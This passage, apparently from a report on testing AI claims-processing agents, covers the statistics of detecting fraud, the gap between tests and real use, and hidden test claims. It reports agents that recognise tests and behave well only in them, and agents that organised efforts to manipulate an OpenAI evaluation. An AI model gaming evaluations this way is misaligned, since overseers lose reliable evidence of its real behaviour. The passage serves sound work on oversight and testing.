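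Measuring how much a check helps can take even more trials. In the earlier example of a shared blind spot, the auditor reduced the share of hostile claims that got through from 2% to 1.2%. The insurer would need about 3,900 hostile claims with the auditor and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. It could save effort by giving the auditor only claims that had already fooled the assessor, but this would not show whether the auditor's presence changes the assessor's behaviour.

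### When the trials differ from real use

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble the claims the system will handle. Even small differences between them can affect the results. Gringras found that changing the same safety questions from multiple choice to open-ended moved models' scores by 5 to 20 points. An insurer that tests its agents only on neatly typed invoices learns little about how they handle blurred photographs.

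Attackers make the problem worse because they do not choose claims at random. If one false invoice in 1,000 gets through, a criminal who finds it can submit it repeatedly. The rate measured in testing is then a poor guide to the insurer's losses, so the insurer still needs to limit total payments.

The calculations also hold only if agents behave the same way when they suspect a test. Törnberg reports that the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation organised efforts to manipulate it. Suppose the insurer's agents recognise 90% of its trials as tests and behave well in all of them. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean trials are evidence of their ordinary behaviour, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. Adding more trials that the agents recognise would not lower the limit.

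An organisation that uses agents to process claims can make its tests harder for them to recognise by building test claims from real files, mixing them into the daily queue and setting the bank account to reject the payments only after the agents have finished. It should also keep investigating a random sample of the claims it has paid. These show how the agents perform in real use, although investigators can count only the false claims they recognise.
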